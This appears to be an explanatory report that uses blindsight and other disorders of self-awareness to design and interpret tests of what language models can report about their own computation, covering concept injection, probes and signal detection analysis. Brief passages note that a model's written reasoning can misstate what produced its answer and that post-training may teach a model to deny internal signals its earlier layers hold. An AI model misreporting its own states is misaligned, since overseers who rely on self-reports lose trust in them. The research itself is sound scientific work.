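# Disorders of self-awareness as guides to testing what AI systems can report about themselves

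## What kinds of access to oneself can come apart?

In disorders of self-awareness, usually caused by brain damage, a person has a false or incomplete picture of what they perceive, what they can do or why they did something. The loss is rarely total, and a patient may lose one kind of access to their own states but keep another. Psychologists have long used such cases to work out which abilities depend on separate processes. Researchers now run comparable experiments on language models, the programs behind chatbots, to find out whether a model's statements about itself carry any information about what goes on inside it. This matters in practice because, as Ferrara (2026) points out in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, several common ways of overseeing AI systems already rely on such statements, for instance when a developer asks a model to criticise its own output or state how confident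 it is.

A patient known as DB had damage to the primary visual cortex, the area of the brain's surface that receives most signals from the eyes, and reported seeing nothing in part of his visual field. Weiskrantz and colleagues flashed a light there and asked him to guess where it was. His eye movements matched its position only weakly, but when he reached with a finger, he matched it very clearly, especially when the light was larger. *Visual perception from the perspective of a representational, non-reductionistic, level-dependent account* recounts that he could also tell an X from an O, and horizontal lines from vertical ones, well above chance. This condition is called blindsight.

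Qwen3-235B, a large language model whose internals are open to researchers, shows a different gap, between detecting a change in its computation and identifying that change. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) added a pattern of numbers representing a known concept to the model's computation, then asked whether it detected an "injected thought" and what the thought was about. When they added the pattern at the most effective depth, the model answered yes in about 54% of its coherent replies. It never did so in 30 runs with no alteration. It was much worse at identifying the concept. Across the whole experiment, it named a specific wrong concept 4,733 times, and three quarters of those answers were "apple", although the researchers had used 821 different concepts.

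So DB acts on information he does not report having, while Qwen correctly reports that something changed but misreports what it was. Calling both "poor introspection" would hide this difference.

### Six kinds of self-access

In this report, a system has self-access when its answers or actions depend on information about its own states or abilities. Describing the cases in the literature requires distinguishing at least six kinds of self-access.

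- Responding to a state. Something inside the system changes what it does, whether or not the system can report it. DB's pointing belongs here. So does a model whose answers shift after researchers disturb its computation, which Ferrara calls "intervention sensitivity" and keeps apart from the ability to report the disturbance.
- Detecting that a state changed. This takes only a yes or a no. A yes counts for something only if it comes more often when there was a change than when there was none.
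- Identifying what changed. In *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026), a study of models that take images as well as text, Qwen3-VL-8B reported 61% of the concepts that researchers added to its computation and named 3.3% of them.
- Knowing how sure to be. A person who is confident when right and doubtful when wrong has this kind of access, even if they are too confident overall. Hulbig (2026), in *The neurological implications of metacognition*, accordingly separates metacognitive sensitivity, the link between confidence and accuracy, from metacognitive bias, the general level of confidence.
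- Knowing why one acted. People sometimes give a plausible and sincere account of their own reasons that is false, which psychologists call confabulation. In one line of experiments that Ferrara cites, people failed to notice that someone had swapped the outcome of their own choice. Models have a version of the same problem: the reasoning that a model writes out before its answer can misstate what produced the answer.
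- Knowing what one can and cannot do. Some patients with a paralysed limb deny the paralysis, a condition called anosognosia. Bottini, Magnani and colleagues (2018), in *Multiple Dissociations in Patients With Disorders of Body Awareness*, describe patients who know that they have lost feeling in a limb and do not know that they cannot move it. They also quote an older observation that patients who deny their paralysis usually raise no objection to staying in bed, so their conduct may reflect a deficit that their words deny.

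All six concern access and report, meaning what information a person or a model has about itself and what it can do with that information or say about it. Whether any of it is felt is a separate question. That question is hard to exclude entirely with patients, because the gap between working vision and felt vision drew researchers to blindsight. The two questions are easier to separate with models. Ferrara describes the property that his tests measure as "a claim about information flow, not about consciousness or self-awareness", and a perfect score on every such test would not show whether a model feels anything.

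### Single and double dissociation

A dissociation is a case in which one ability is impaired or absent while a related one is intact. Chater and Ganis (1991) give an everyday example in *Double Dissociation and Isolable Cognitive Processes*. Many people can walk normally but can hardly run, because running puts more strain on the same lungs and legs, not because it uses different parts of the body. With a single dissociation, it is always possible that the lost ability may just have been the harder one.

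A person with a broken leg can throw but not run, and a person with a broken arm can run but not throw. This pattern, in which each person keeps the ability the other has lost, is called a double dissociation. A difference in difficulty between the tasks does not easily explain it, because neither task can be the harder one for both people. Psychologists usually take a double dissociation as evidence that the two abilities depend on at least partly separate components.

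*Double Dissociation* (Davies, 2010) describes the classic pair of patients, HM and KF, from research on memory. Surgeons had removed parts of the temporal lobes on both sides of HM's brain. He could still repeat back a string of six digits, but he could not commit new events to long-term memory. This fitted the theory of the time, in which everything passed through a short-term store before reaching long-term memory. On that theory, HM had lost only the later stage. Then Elizabeth Warrington examined KF, a man with a severe head injury who could recall only the first of two digits and yet learned new material normally. When she told her colleague Tim Shallice about him, Shallice replied that such a patient was theoretically impossible. KF's case shifted support towards theories in which information can reach long-term memory without passing through the short-term store for spoken material.

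Shallice later refined the method by comparing patients on the same task. HM does better than KF on digits, and KF does better than HM on new learning. This is stronger evidence for separate components than finding that HM does better on digits than on new learning while KF does the opposite, because mild and severe damage to one shared system can sometimes produce that pattern. Davies argues that even the stronger evidence supports separate components only as the best available explanation and never proves them.

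DB's case alone is a single dissociation, since he can still point to targets but does not report seeing them. Bottini and colleagues cite double dissociations between anosognosia, here the denial of a paralysis, and neglect, a failure to attend to one side of space. Either can occur without the other, which counts against the idea that people deny a paralysis merely because they ignore that side of the body.

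### How a language model computes, and how researchers read and alter it

A language model receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every token that could come next. It selects one, appends it to the text and repeats the process. To compute these probabilities, the model turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes the list through a stack of layers. Each layer adds its result to a running total, so the output takes shape gradually, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains. Activations are the numbers the model computes at each layer while it processes a particular text, whereas its weights are set during training and stay fixed during use. Gemma3-27B, an open model used in several of the self-report experiments, has 62 layers.

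Pre-training on a large body of text produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant. Developers first train it on example answers, which is called supervised fine-tuning. They may then use preference training, in which the model learns from pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning, in which it learns from rewards. Post-training also shapes how a model answers questions about itself, including whether it denies having any internal states.

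Researchers alter a model's activations by a method called concept injection. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of recording a model's activations on a prompt in capital letters and subtracting its activations on a control prompt. The result is a vector, or list of numbers, that represents "all caps". The vector for a concept is v = a(concept) − a(baseline). To inject it, researchers pick a layer and replace the activations h with h + αv, where α sets the strength. Lederman and Mahowald compute their detection rates from coherent replies only, because too strong an injection turns the model's output into nonsense. In a sham trial, the model gets the same question but nothing is added to its activations.

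Ferrara notes that an experimenter cannot set a specific representation in someone's brain and then ask about it, whereas with a model the researcher knows what changed, where and by how much. But *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) points out that if researchers add a "bread" vector in a late layer, it is unsurprising that the model outputs the word "bread". The injection may push the concept's name straight into the answer, so a correct name does not show that the model detected anything.

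Researchers can also read activations without changing them, by training a simple classifier, called a probe, to recover some property from them. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, trace the popularity of probes to studies in the 2010s that tested whether a layer's activations contained information such as grammatical categories or sentence length. A probe might distinguish altered runs from unaltered ones. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it, as *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) also warns.

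A model's final step converts the last layer's activations into a score for each possible token. The logit lens applies that same step to an earlier layer, so it needs no trained classifier. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) writes this as z = Wh, where h is the state at the chosen layer, W is the model's output matrix and z is the list of scores. A researcher can use the lens to compare the scores for "yes" and "no" halfway through the model's computation, though readings from early layers can be noisy.

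### Sensitivity and criterion

Suppose a person studies 25 faces, then sees the same 25 again and answers "yes, I saw it before" to each one. The experimenter learns nothing from this perfect score, because someone with no memory could get it by always answering yes. Wixted (2026) uses this example in *Signal Detection Theory* to show why a test needs new faces as well as old ones. The experimenter can then measure both the hit rate, which is the share of old faces that get a yes, and the false-alarm rate, which is the share of new faces that get a yes. When a model is tested with concept injection, runs with an added vector take the place of the old faces, and sham trials replace the new ones.

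Signal detection theory assumes that each item produces some amount of internal evidence, which varies from trial to trial, and that the respondent answers yes when the evidence passes a threshold. The threshold is the criterion. Sensitivity is how far apart the two kinds of trial lie on the scale of evidence, wherever the criterion sits, and the usual measure of it is

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate).

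The function z converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations. Wixted compares a participant with 84% hits and 16% false alarms to one with 98% hits and 50% false alarms. The first gets more answers correct, 84% against 74%, but d′ is about 2 for both. Their memories are equally good, but the second participant needs less evidence before saying yes.

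The same arithmetic changes how one interprets results from models. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* tested Gemma3-27B before and after post-training. The base model reported an injected thought in roughly 40% of trials with an injection and 42% of trials without one, so its d′ is about zero. The post-trained version, at one fairly weak injection strength, reported only 10.8% of injections but had no false alarms, so only its reports are evidence that a thought was injected.

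When the false-alarm rate is exactly zero, d′ has no finite value, because z of zero is minus infinity. A common remedy replaces the zero with half a false alarm divided by the number of blank trials. For Qwen3-235B at its best layer, with 53.9% hits and no false alarms in 30 blank trials, this gives a d′ of about 2.2. With no false alarms in 300 blank trials, it would be about 3.0. A d′ corrected this way therefore depends partly on how many blank trials the researchers ran.

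*Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) explains that d′ is independent of the criterion only if the evidence follows a bell curve of the same width on both kinds of trial. Many researchers prefer AUROC, the area under a curve that plots hits against false alarms for every possible criterion. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen altered trial has a higher score than a randomly chosen sham trial, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Under the bell-curve assumption, a d′ of 2 corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.92. AUROC is most informative with a graded score, such as a confidence rating or the probability that a model gives to "yes", because a yes or no answer supplies only one point on the curve. It can also measure how well confidence separates correct answers from incorrect ones.

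### First-order and second-order processing, and privileged access

First-order processing is about the task or the world, such as where the light is or which word comes next. Second-order processing represents the system's own first-order states, for example that the visual signal was faint or that the last answer was a guess. Hulbig describes an equivalent division between an object level, which does the task, and a meta level, which monitors and adjusts it. The two can separate in healthy people. Hulbig cites studies in which magnetic stimulation disrupted the lateral prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, and made people worse at judging their own accuracy but not at the task itself.

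A statement about oneself can be correct without any second-order processing. Someone who predicts that they will get a long multiplication wrong may be relying on the fact that most people do. Likewise, a model may say that it makes certain mistakes because it learned from its training text that language models do, without using any information about its present state.

The idea of privileged access separates these cases. A system has privileged access when it holds information about its own states that an observer who sees its inputs and outputs could not get as easily. A speaker who learns that they are nervous by seeing their hands shake has no privileged access to that fact by that route, since the audience can see the shaking too. Testing for privileged access therefore means comparing the system with an observer. In Ferrara's design, a self-report has to beat what a copy of the model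 can infer from the visible output alone. Lederman and Mahowald describe another version, in which Binder and colleagues found that a model predicted its own behaviour more accurately than a different model trained on records of that behaviour. They also cite work by Song and colleagues in which some smaller models failed to introspect about their own knowledge of language.

A model could have privileged access without second-order processing, though the two are easy to confuse. An injected vector might disrupt a model's ordinary processing of the text enough to make it answer "yes, something is unusual". An observer who saw only the text could not detect the disruption, so the model's access would be privileged. But the model might respond the same way to a strange sentence in its prompt. In that case it would be reacting to oddness in general, and nothing in its computation would represent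 the oddness as its own.

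## What does blindsight show?

People with blindsight act on visual information that they do not report having. The usual explanation is that they are not aware of it, but a person who sees faintly and reports seeing something only when certain can produce much the same results. In their long debate over which explanation fits the patients, researchers have developed methods for comparing people's reports with their performance, and these methods also apply to language models.

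### The damage and the pathways that survive

The primary visual cortex, or V1, is at the back of the brain. Each half of V1 handles the opposite half of the visual field, so damage on the left takes away sight on the right, whichever eye the person uses. Doctors map the loss by flashing small lights at many positions and asking the patient to press a button whenever they see one. The blind field is the area where the patient never presses the button.

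Some signals from the eyes bypass V1. *Phenomenal consciousness* (2025) describes an evolutionarily older pathway to the optic tectum, in the midbrain, and gives a first-hand account of Helen, a rhesus monkey, after Weiskrantz surgically removed her V1. A year after the operation she seemed completely blind. Within a week of games with a researcher she was reaching out to touch a small flashing light, and seven years later she could run around an arena, avoid obstacles and pick up peanuts. *Human blindsight is mediated by an intact geniculo-extrastriate pathway* attributes blindsight in people to a different pathway, which runs from a relay station deep in the brain straight to visual areas beyond V1. Twelve of the 17 patients in that study did better than chance when asked which of two time intervals contained a target in their blind field.

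Not everyone with this kind of damage has blindsight. In *Pulvinar Lesions Disrupt Fear-Related Implicit Visual Processing in Hemianopic Patients*, none of 12 patients beat chance at detecting a target in the blind field, with scores from 46% to 55%. Much of what researchers believe about blindsight comes from studies of a few patients.

### The founding studies

Pöppel, Held and Frost published the first demonstration of blindsight in 1973, according to *A Scientific Approach to Conscious Experience, Introspection, and Unconscious Processing*. Their patients insisted they saw nothing in the blind field, yet located lights there when asked to guess. *Behavioral Consequences and Cortical Reorganization in Homonymous Hemianopia* reports that the patients did this by moving their eyes towards the light, and thought they were right only by luck. It adds that in a replication, patients moved their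 eyes to the light but did no better than chance when asked to say whether one had appeared.

Weiskrantz and colleagues named the condition in 1974, after testing DB, whose brain damage was on the right and whose blind field was on the left. DB could tell an X from an O, but he was probably using the directions of the lines rather than recognizing the shapes. *Blindsight Is Qualitatively Degraded Conscious Vision* (Phillips, 2021) describes later tests in which he did no better than chance when the two figures had parts at matching angles, and could not tell a triangle with straight sides from one with curved sides. He also spoke of a feeling that the O was "smooth" and the X "jagged". His correct answers to "X or O?" showed that he was getting some information about the figures, but not that it was information about letters.

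DB's case is also less clear than it first appeared. Metal clips in his brain prevent an accurate scan of the damage, and he seems to have recovered some ordinary sight. Trevethan et al. (2006) found that he could detect a pattern at 8% contrast in his blind field but needed 12% in his sighted field.

GY, the most studied blindsight patient, lost nearly all of V1 in his left hemisphere after a road accident at the age of eight. As a boy he used to walk into lamp-posts on his right. In the laboratory he could sometimes judge the direction of a moving target almost perfectly. However, *Motion discrimination in cortically blind patients* (2001) warns that moving targets can be so noticeable that it is hard to tell whether patients are blind to them. The evidence for vision without any awareness comes mainly from tests with still targets.

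Cowey and Stoerig (1995) looked for the same pattern in monkeys with V1 damage, so they had to give the animals a way to report seeing nothing. In one task, a monkey touched the position of a light. In the other, some trials had no light, and the monkey earned its reward on those trials by pressing a large outlined square. The monkeys could locate lights in the blind field, but they classed such lights as blanks when the square was available. *Roots of blindsight* credits this result with narrowing the gap between the human and the animal evidence. In the follow-up, *Visual detection in monkeys with blindsight* (1997), all three monkeys treated a light well above the normal threshold as a blank trial.

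The design had flaws. Yoshida and Isa (2015) point out in *Signal detection analysis of blindsight in monkeys* that the animals did the two tasks months apart and that the square was on the screen in only one of them. Monkeys with this damage almost always look first at whatever stands out in their good field, so the square may simply have drawn their gaze.

### Betting instead of reporting

Patients may differ over what counts as "seeing" or being "aware". *Post-decision wagering objectively measures awareness* (Persaud, McLeod and Cowey, 2007) explains that betting avoids this problem because participants need to understand only how to place a bet. In its experiment, GY decided whether a target had appeared in his blind field, then bet a small or a large amount on being right. He decided correctly 70% of the time but placed the best bet only 48% of the time. The paper concludes that he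 did not know his decisions were correct.

Schurger and Sher objected that GY may simply have disliked losing. If he felt 70% sure of an answer, a large bet would pay off on average, but he would prefer a small one if a loss mattered to him more than about 2.3 times as much as an equal gain (0.7 divided by 0.3). His bets would then look poor even if he knew how often he was right. Phillips adds that the payoffs made it best to bet high every time, whatever one knew. With equal gains and losses, each unit staked at 70% accuracy earns 0.4 units on average. A person with no idea which answers were right could have bet perfectly by following that rule, so neither good nor bad bets in this design are strong evidence about awareness.

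A later experiment by Persaud and colleagues (2011) deals with part of the objection. They weakened the stimuli in GY's good field until he did equally well in both fields. Michel and Lau (2021), in *Is Blindsight Possible Under Signal Detection Theory?*, point out that he bet high just as often in the blind field, so he was no more afraid of losing there. But his high bets matched his correct answers less closely than in the good field. He seems to have known he was doing well overall, but not which answers were correct.

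### How caution can imitate blindsight

Imagine someone with weak but ordinary vision who hates to claim they saw something that was not there. Half the trials contain a faint light and half are blank. This person says yes on 16% of the trials with a light and on 2% of the blank ones. They miss 84% of the lights, and an experimenter might well call them blind. Their sensitivity is

d′ = z(0.16) − z(0.02) = −0.99 − (−2.05) ≈ 1.06.

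Now the experimenter changes the question. Each trial has two intervals, a light appears in one of them, and the person must say which. This is a two-alternative forced choice. As UNSW's *Alternative designs* explains, the observer only has to compare the two internal responses and pick the larger, so no criterion comes into it. The difference between the two responses is d′ on average. Because it contains the noise of both intervals, its standard deviation is √2 instead of 1. So

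proportion correct = Φ(d′/√2) = Φ(0.75) ≈ 0.77,

where Φ is the reverse of z and turns a distance on the bell curve back into a proportion. A person who denies seeing 84% of the lights goes on to "guess" correctly 77% of the time. There is no dissociation here, because one faint signal supports both answers.

The table shows three observers with this sensitivity. The criterion is in standard deviations from the neutral point, and the last row uses the value that Azzopardi and Cowey obtained from GY in a yes/no task.

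| Observer | Criterion | Yes when a light appears | Yes when nothing appears | Correct in forced choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0 | 70% | 30% | 77% |
| Cautious | 1.52 | 16% | 2% | 77% |
| As cautious as GY | 1.87 | 9% | 1% | 77% |

The argument is older than research on blindsight. In experiments from 1898 onwards, people said they could not see dim or distant figures, but then guessed them well above chance. Sidis, an early researcher, attributed the correct guesses to a hidden second self. Signal detection theorists later argued that the participants had seen the figures, but too weakly to say so. Campion, Latto and Smith applied the same reasoning to blindsight in 1983.

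The same point applies to language models. Like the cautious observer, the post-trained Gemma3-27B missed most injected thoughts but raised no false alarms. Its low rate of yes answers cannot show that the missed injections left no usable trace.

### Differences that caution does not explain

The remedy is to measure sensitivity in both tasks with the same stimulus and check whether the two values agree after correcting for the factor of √2. Azzopardi and Cowey (1997), in *Is blindsight like normal, near-threshold vision?*, did this with GY. He was significantly more sensitive in forced choice than in the yes/no task, while people with normal vision were not. A strict criterion alone could not have produced this result, because it lowers the number of yes answers without changing d′.

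A year later, Azzopardi and Cowey compared still and moving targets in *Blindsight and visual awareness*. They found that GY's criterion was very strict in the yes/no task and almost neutral in forced choice. It was also almost neutral when they told him to guess whenever he was unsure. For moving targets, his sensitivity was the same in both tasks. His apparent blindness to motion was therefore due to caution, as the critics had said, and only the result for still targets remained unexplained.

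Yoshida and Isa repeated the comparison with two monkeys, T and A, using identical targets in both tasks within a single session. In the forced-choice task, the monkeys looked towards one of two possible positions. In the yes/no task, they looked towards the target if there was one and otherwise kept their eyes still. Yoshida and Isa predicted the yes/no score from the forced-choice score by allowing for lucky guesses. A monkey that is right 93.8% of the time in forced choice must have detected about 87.6% of the targets and guessed the rest.

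| Target | Monkey | Correct in forced choice | Predicted for yes/no | Found in yes/no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear, in the blind field | T | 93.8% | 87.6% | 50.6% |
| Clear, in the blind field | A | 92.4% | 84.8% | 58.3% |
| Faint, in the good field | T | 83.3% | 66.6% | 70.0% |
| Faint, in the good field | A | 91.2% | 82.4% | 83.9% |

The shortfall appears only in the blind field, so faintness alone does not cause it. The researchers then varied how often a target appeared, which shifted the monkeys' criterion for responding yes, and plotted hits against false alarms over more than 10,000 trials. Sensitivity in the blind field was still lower in the yes/no task, though above zero. The monkeys were also biased towards yes in that field, clearly in T's case and less certainly in A's, so over-caution cannot explain the shortfall.

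But both measures of sensitivity assume that the criterion is fixed. If it drifts from trial to trial, the drift has the same effect on yes/no answers as extra noise in the evidence. When the drift has standard deviation s, the measured value becomes d′/√(1 + s²), so with s equal to 1, a true d′ of 1.5 comes out as 1.06. Forced choice is unaffected, since it uses no criterion. Azzopardi and Cowey themselves proposed this explanation in 2001, after finding that GY's answers to some stimuli depended on his previous answers, as they would if his criterion were badly controlled. Phillips adopts the explanation. He thinks GY ignores his blind field in everyday life, and so has little experience to help him keep his criterion steady. He also notes that the √2 rule sometimes fails in people with normal vision.

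Michel and Lau ask why the criterion should drift for still targets and hold steady for moving ones. They suggest that the drift is a symptom of missing awareness. A patient who doesn't see the target can't base a yes on seeing it, so they have to invent a rule for when to say yes, and may keep changing it. Phillips could answer that patients make some everyday use of motion in the blind field. Michel and Lau find that plausible but say there is no evidence for it.

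### Faint vision or missing awareness?

Phillips holds that people with blindsight have conscious but very poor and strange vision, which they mostly decline to call seeing. If so, they should report more when asked differently, and in several experiments they did. When Stoerig and Barth told GY to press a button when he saw something, he pressed for almost nothing in his blind field. When they changed the instruction to "when you are aware of something", he pressed for stimuli across large parts of it.

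Finer answer scales have a similar effect. Overgaard, Fehl and colleagues (2008), in *Seeing without Seeing?*, reproduced the usual signs of blindsight in a patient called GR. When they then used a four-point scale from no experience to clear experience, her above-chance performance went with vague but conscious vision. Mazzi, Bagattini and Savazzi (2016), in *Blind-Sight vs. Degraded-Sight*, compared two scales in SL, whose left V1 had been completely destroyed. When SL could answer only "seen" or "guessed", her guesses included trials that she would have called weak experience on the longer scale. When she reported no experience on the longer scale, she performed at chance.

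Phillips also suggests why GY would be so reluctant. Whatever reaches him from the blind field seems to lack shape and colour. GY could tell red from blue 92% of the time, but only 48% of the time when he kept his eyes closed until the patch had appeared. This suggests he had relied on how strongly its arrival stood out. He is also not a neutral witness, because laboratories fly him around the world, he reads the papers about himself, and his fame depends on his not seeing.

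*The nature of blindsight*, a 2022 review, counts one experiment as evidence for unconscious vision because GY, a patient with blindsight, could not use the information flexibly, but the same caution might explain the result.

Persaud and Cowey asked GY to choose the position where a striped pattern had not appeared. When the pattern was shown at high contrast in his blind field, he wrongly chose its actual position 62% of the time, almost as often as when he was asked where it was (64%). *The nature of blindsight* takes such failures as a sign that the information was not conscious. Phillips replies that GY may have followed a simple rule of choosing the position that gave the stronger impression and switching only if he saw the pattern. Under this rule, a person who rarely admits to seeing anything would rarely switch.

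Michel and Lau accept that patients are aware of some stimuli but deny that this awareness explains their correct answers, because a patient cannot tell whether a line was horizontal or vertical from a bare feeling that something happened. They also note that SL was at chance in four of her five tasks and still reported awareness on more than half the trials, so her reports often had nothing to do with the feature she was judging. In the 2011 experiment with equal performance in both fields, GY reported awareness on 43% of trials in the good field and 3% in the blind one. Tiredness or a cautious personality would have affected both fields, and studies of healthy people suggest that observers struggle to keep different criteria for different places at once.

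Michel and Lau's main theoretical point is that there may be two thresholds. One is the response criterion, the threshold for saying yes. The other may be a perceptual criterion, the amount of sensory activity the brain needs before the person experiences anything. For example, nerve cells that respond to elephants sometimes fire spontaneously without making the person see an elephant. If V1 damage keeps sensory activity below the perceptual criterion, a patient will appear cautious about saying yes because they see nothing. Michel and Lau turn to other evidence because yes/no answers alone are not enough to distinguish the two thresholds. In one experiment, researchers altered the activity of V1 cells in mice on unpredictable trials. This shifted the animals' measured criterion with little effect on sensitivity, and the changes came too quickly for the mice to have adjusted a decision rule.

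Phillips's account would be hard to defend if patients could discriminate some class of stimuli but never reported any experience of them, however researchers varied the instructions, the scale or the incentives. He says no such class is known. He also concedes that his account would lose its advantage in simplicity if there were good independent evidence for a perceptual criterion. Michel and Lau want him to identify some functional difference that the supposed faint experiences make, beyond the reports they are meant to explain. They also worry that if every shift of criterion counts by definition as only a change in reporting, no result could show a loss of awareness at equal sensitivity.

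The evidence for vision without any awareness is thin. It depends heavily on GY, who also has a small lesion in his right parietal cortex and whose answers change with the wording of the question. A difference in criterion could explain the 43% and 3% rates of saying yes. The gap in sensitivity for still targets is much harder to dismiss, since it appears in GY and both monkeys and remains after correction for bias. In those cases, the yes/no answers carry less of the available information than the forced choices do. Whether the cause is absent experience or an unsteady threshold remains open, and the two explanations call for different remedies. A better-worded question or a finer scale can recover a report that caution suppressed, but it can't supply information that never reaches the process that produces the report.

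### Comparing performance and report

This dispute produced a procedure that works whichever side is right. On each trial, the respondent makes a forced choice about the stimulus and then reports whether they noticed it, preferably on a graded scale. Using the same trials for both tasks avoids the problem with the first monkey studies, which ran the tasks months apart. If the researcher mixes in blank trials, they can calculate an AUROC from the graded reports.

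The researcher also needs a reference condition with equal performance, because otherwise poor reports might only reflect a weak signal. Persaud and colleagues created one by weakening the stimuli in GY's good field, and Yoshida and Isa used faint targets.

People with equal scores may still be using different information. Phillips notes that a colour-blind person can read a traffic light from the position of the lamp. Lau and Passingham found two timings at which healthy people identified a briefly shown shape equally well but reported seeing it less often at one of them. At that timing, the shape fused with the pattern that followed it, and people could work out the answer from the combined image without seeing the shape separately. So the forced choice and the report should concern the same feature, and the researcher should check that people cannot get the answer from another cue.

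*Is Signal Strength a Confound in Consciousness Research?* raises a deeper doubt about matching. If a strong signal is part of being conscious of something, holding signal strength equal removes part of what researchers are trying to study, much as one cannot study the effects of height while holding bone length fixed. This is a serious problem for a theory of consciousness, but it matters less for self-access, where the aim is to find out whether information that guides a choice also reaches the report. If choices are equally accurate in two conditions, but reports distinguish real trials from blanks in only one, then information has been lost between the choice and the report in the other.

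## Do language models hold information about themselves that they do not report?

Before anyone tested chatbots for self-access, researchers built small neural networks that imitated blindsight. In *Know Thyself*, Pasquali, Timmermans and Cleeremans (2010) modelled GY's betting with a pair of networks. The first learned the task. The second received information about the first one's processing and learned to bet high or low on whether its answer was correct. With weak stimuli, the first network could still choose well while the second bet poorly, much as GY had.

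Developers do not build a separate network into a language model to monitor its computation, so any ability it has to report on that computation must have come from learning to predict text or from post-training. Researchers can read and alter the model's activations, which lets them check whether an internal event leaves a trace there and whether the model reports it.

### Real and sham alterations

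Ferrara did this with eight open models from seven developers, ranging from 0.5 to 15 billion parameters. In each trial, Ferrara ran a model on an ordinary benchmark question, such as a maths problem, once normally and once with one part of its computation altered, for instance by scaling the activations at one layer. Ferrara then asked the model whether its computation had changed and how confident it was. In the main tests, Ferrara asked this before the model had written an answer, so it could not infer the change from odd output of its own.

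Besides sham trials, the design has two controls. The first uses random changes, adjusted to disturb the output as much as the real alteration does, to identify a model that notices only general damage. The second is the text-only observer mentioned earlier, a copy of the model that sees only the visible text.

Ferrara did not fully achieve this design. The random change disturbed the output as much as the real one in only one model, Qwen2.5-7B. In Mistral-7B it disturbed the output about 40% more than the real change did, and in the other six models it had a standard size that was not adjusted for its effect. The observer was the weakest of the three that Ferrara had specified. These gaps matter less because no model got past the sham trials.

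Across 11,216 pairs of altered and sham trials, all from Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, the reports had an AUROC of about 0.5007, where 0.5 is chance. Ferrara then used an equivalence test, which finds the largest effect that would still fit the data, and put the advantage over guessing below 0.15 percentage points. The test of all eight models produced only 508 usable pairs, with a pooled d′ (a measure of how well the reports separate altered from sham trials) of zero and a 95% interval from −0.04 to 0.04. Further tests on three models, with alterations to other components and at six depths, did not change the result.

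The table shows the answers from the two most thoroughly tested models and what probes detected in their activations. The yes rates come from the smaller test of all eight models.

| | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Reports a change after an alteration | 0% | 95% |
| Reports a change after a sham | 0% | 90% |
| AUROC of the reports | 0.5005 | 0.5011 |
| Probe accuracy at the altered layer | 95.8% | 75.0% |
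| Probe accuracy at later layers | 100% | 100% |

Qwen denies every change and Mistral affirms nearly every one. An answer that never varies has an AUROC of exactly 0.5, however much information the model holds about the change. The tight limit therefore applies only to these models' answers to this question, and a different question might elicit more information. The alterations did affect the models' replies. In the tests on three models, 14.4% were unreadable after an alteration, compared with 11.1% after a sham.

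The probe results are strong, but each rests on only 48 test cases. The probes also averaged the activations over the whole prompt, whereas a model forms its answer at the last position. Perfect accuracy at a late layer therefore doesn't quite prove that the information had reached that position.

To check that the procedure could detect a true report, Ferrara fine-tuned a copy of Qwen2.5-7B to report one kind of alteration at one layer. The fine-tuned copy correctly classified all 100 altered trials and all 100 sham trials, with directions not used in its training. Its d′ of 5.15 is the highest value possible with 100 trials of each kind after the usual correction for perfect scores.

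### A constant "no" with varying confidence

In all 94 altered trials and all 96 sham trials with a readable answer, Qwen2.5-7B reported that nothing had changed. But its stated confidence averaged 0.62 after an alteration and 0.86 after a sham. Confidence separated the two kinds of trial with an AUROC of 0.647 (95% interval 0.572 to 0.723).

Qwen's confidence carries some information that its choice lacks entirely. This resembles blindsight in that one response partly reveals something the model denies in another, but in GY the pattern was reversed, with his choices carrying information that his bets largely lacked.

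The cautious observer is a closer match, as are the patients whose faint vision showed up once researchers gave them a finer scale. "No, and I'm sure" and "no, but I'm less sure" can be two points on a single scale of evidence. If the evidence follows bell curves of equal width, then

d′ = √2 × z(0.647) ≈ 0.53.

A respondent with this weak sensitivity and a very strict criterion would never say yes, but would still reveal something through their confidence.

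A forced-choice test could show whether a model holds more information about itself than it reports. Researchers could give the model two passages, alter its computation during only one, and ask it which one. If Qwen used the same evidence in this test as in its reports, its expected share of correct choices would equal its AUROC, or about 65%. Only a clearly higher score would suggest a gap like the one Azzopardi and Cowey found between GY's sensitivity to still targets in forced choices and in his reports.

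There are also reasons to doubt the result itself. It is the largest of eight estimates, and Ferrara did not correct for selecting the largest. The next largest, for GLM-4-9B, drops to 0.571 when scored as a comparison of altered and sham trials. Ferrara also compared Qwen's confidence only with sham trials, and a random disturbance might lower it just as much. A disrupted model might become less sure of everything, including simple facts such as the capital of France.

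### Denial in the output, a signal in earlier layers

Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, found a larger hidden signal in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, a 64-layer model. They changed the timing of concept injection, adding a concept vector only while the model processed a first exchange whose wording they had fixed in advance. They then removed the vector and asked whether the model detected an injected thought. A model stores intermediate results for each token it processes and can use them when processing later tokens. The transcript is identical with and without the injection, so any difference in the answer must come from these stored results.

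With no further information, the probability of "yes" was 0.2% without an injection and 0.3% with one. The researchers then added a document explaining how a model could draw on its earlier states, along with the abstract of a paper reporting that some models can. This raised the probability of "yes" to 0.8% without an injection and 39.9% with one. If these probabilities are treated as false-alarm and hit rates, d′ rises from about 0.1 to about 2.2. A shift of criterion alone would have left d′ unchanged, so the document did more than make the model generally more likely to say "yes".

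The logit lens showed a difference between injected and normal runs starting at about layer 48. The difference peaked around layers 58 to 62, where the probability of "yes" approached 100% after an injection. The signal then fell sharply in the last two or three layers. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues suggest that post-training may have taught the model to deny such things, though they did not test this.

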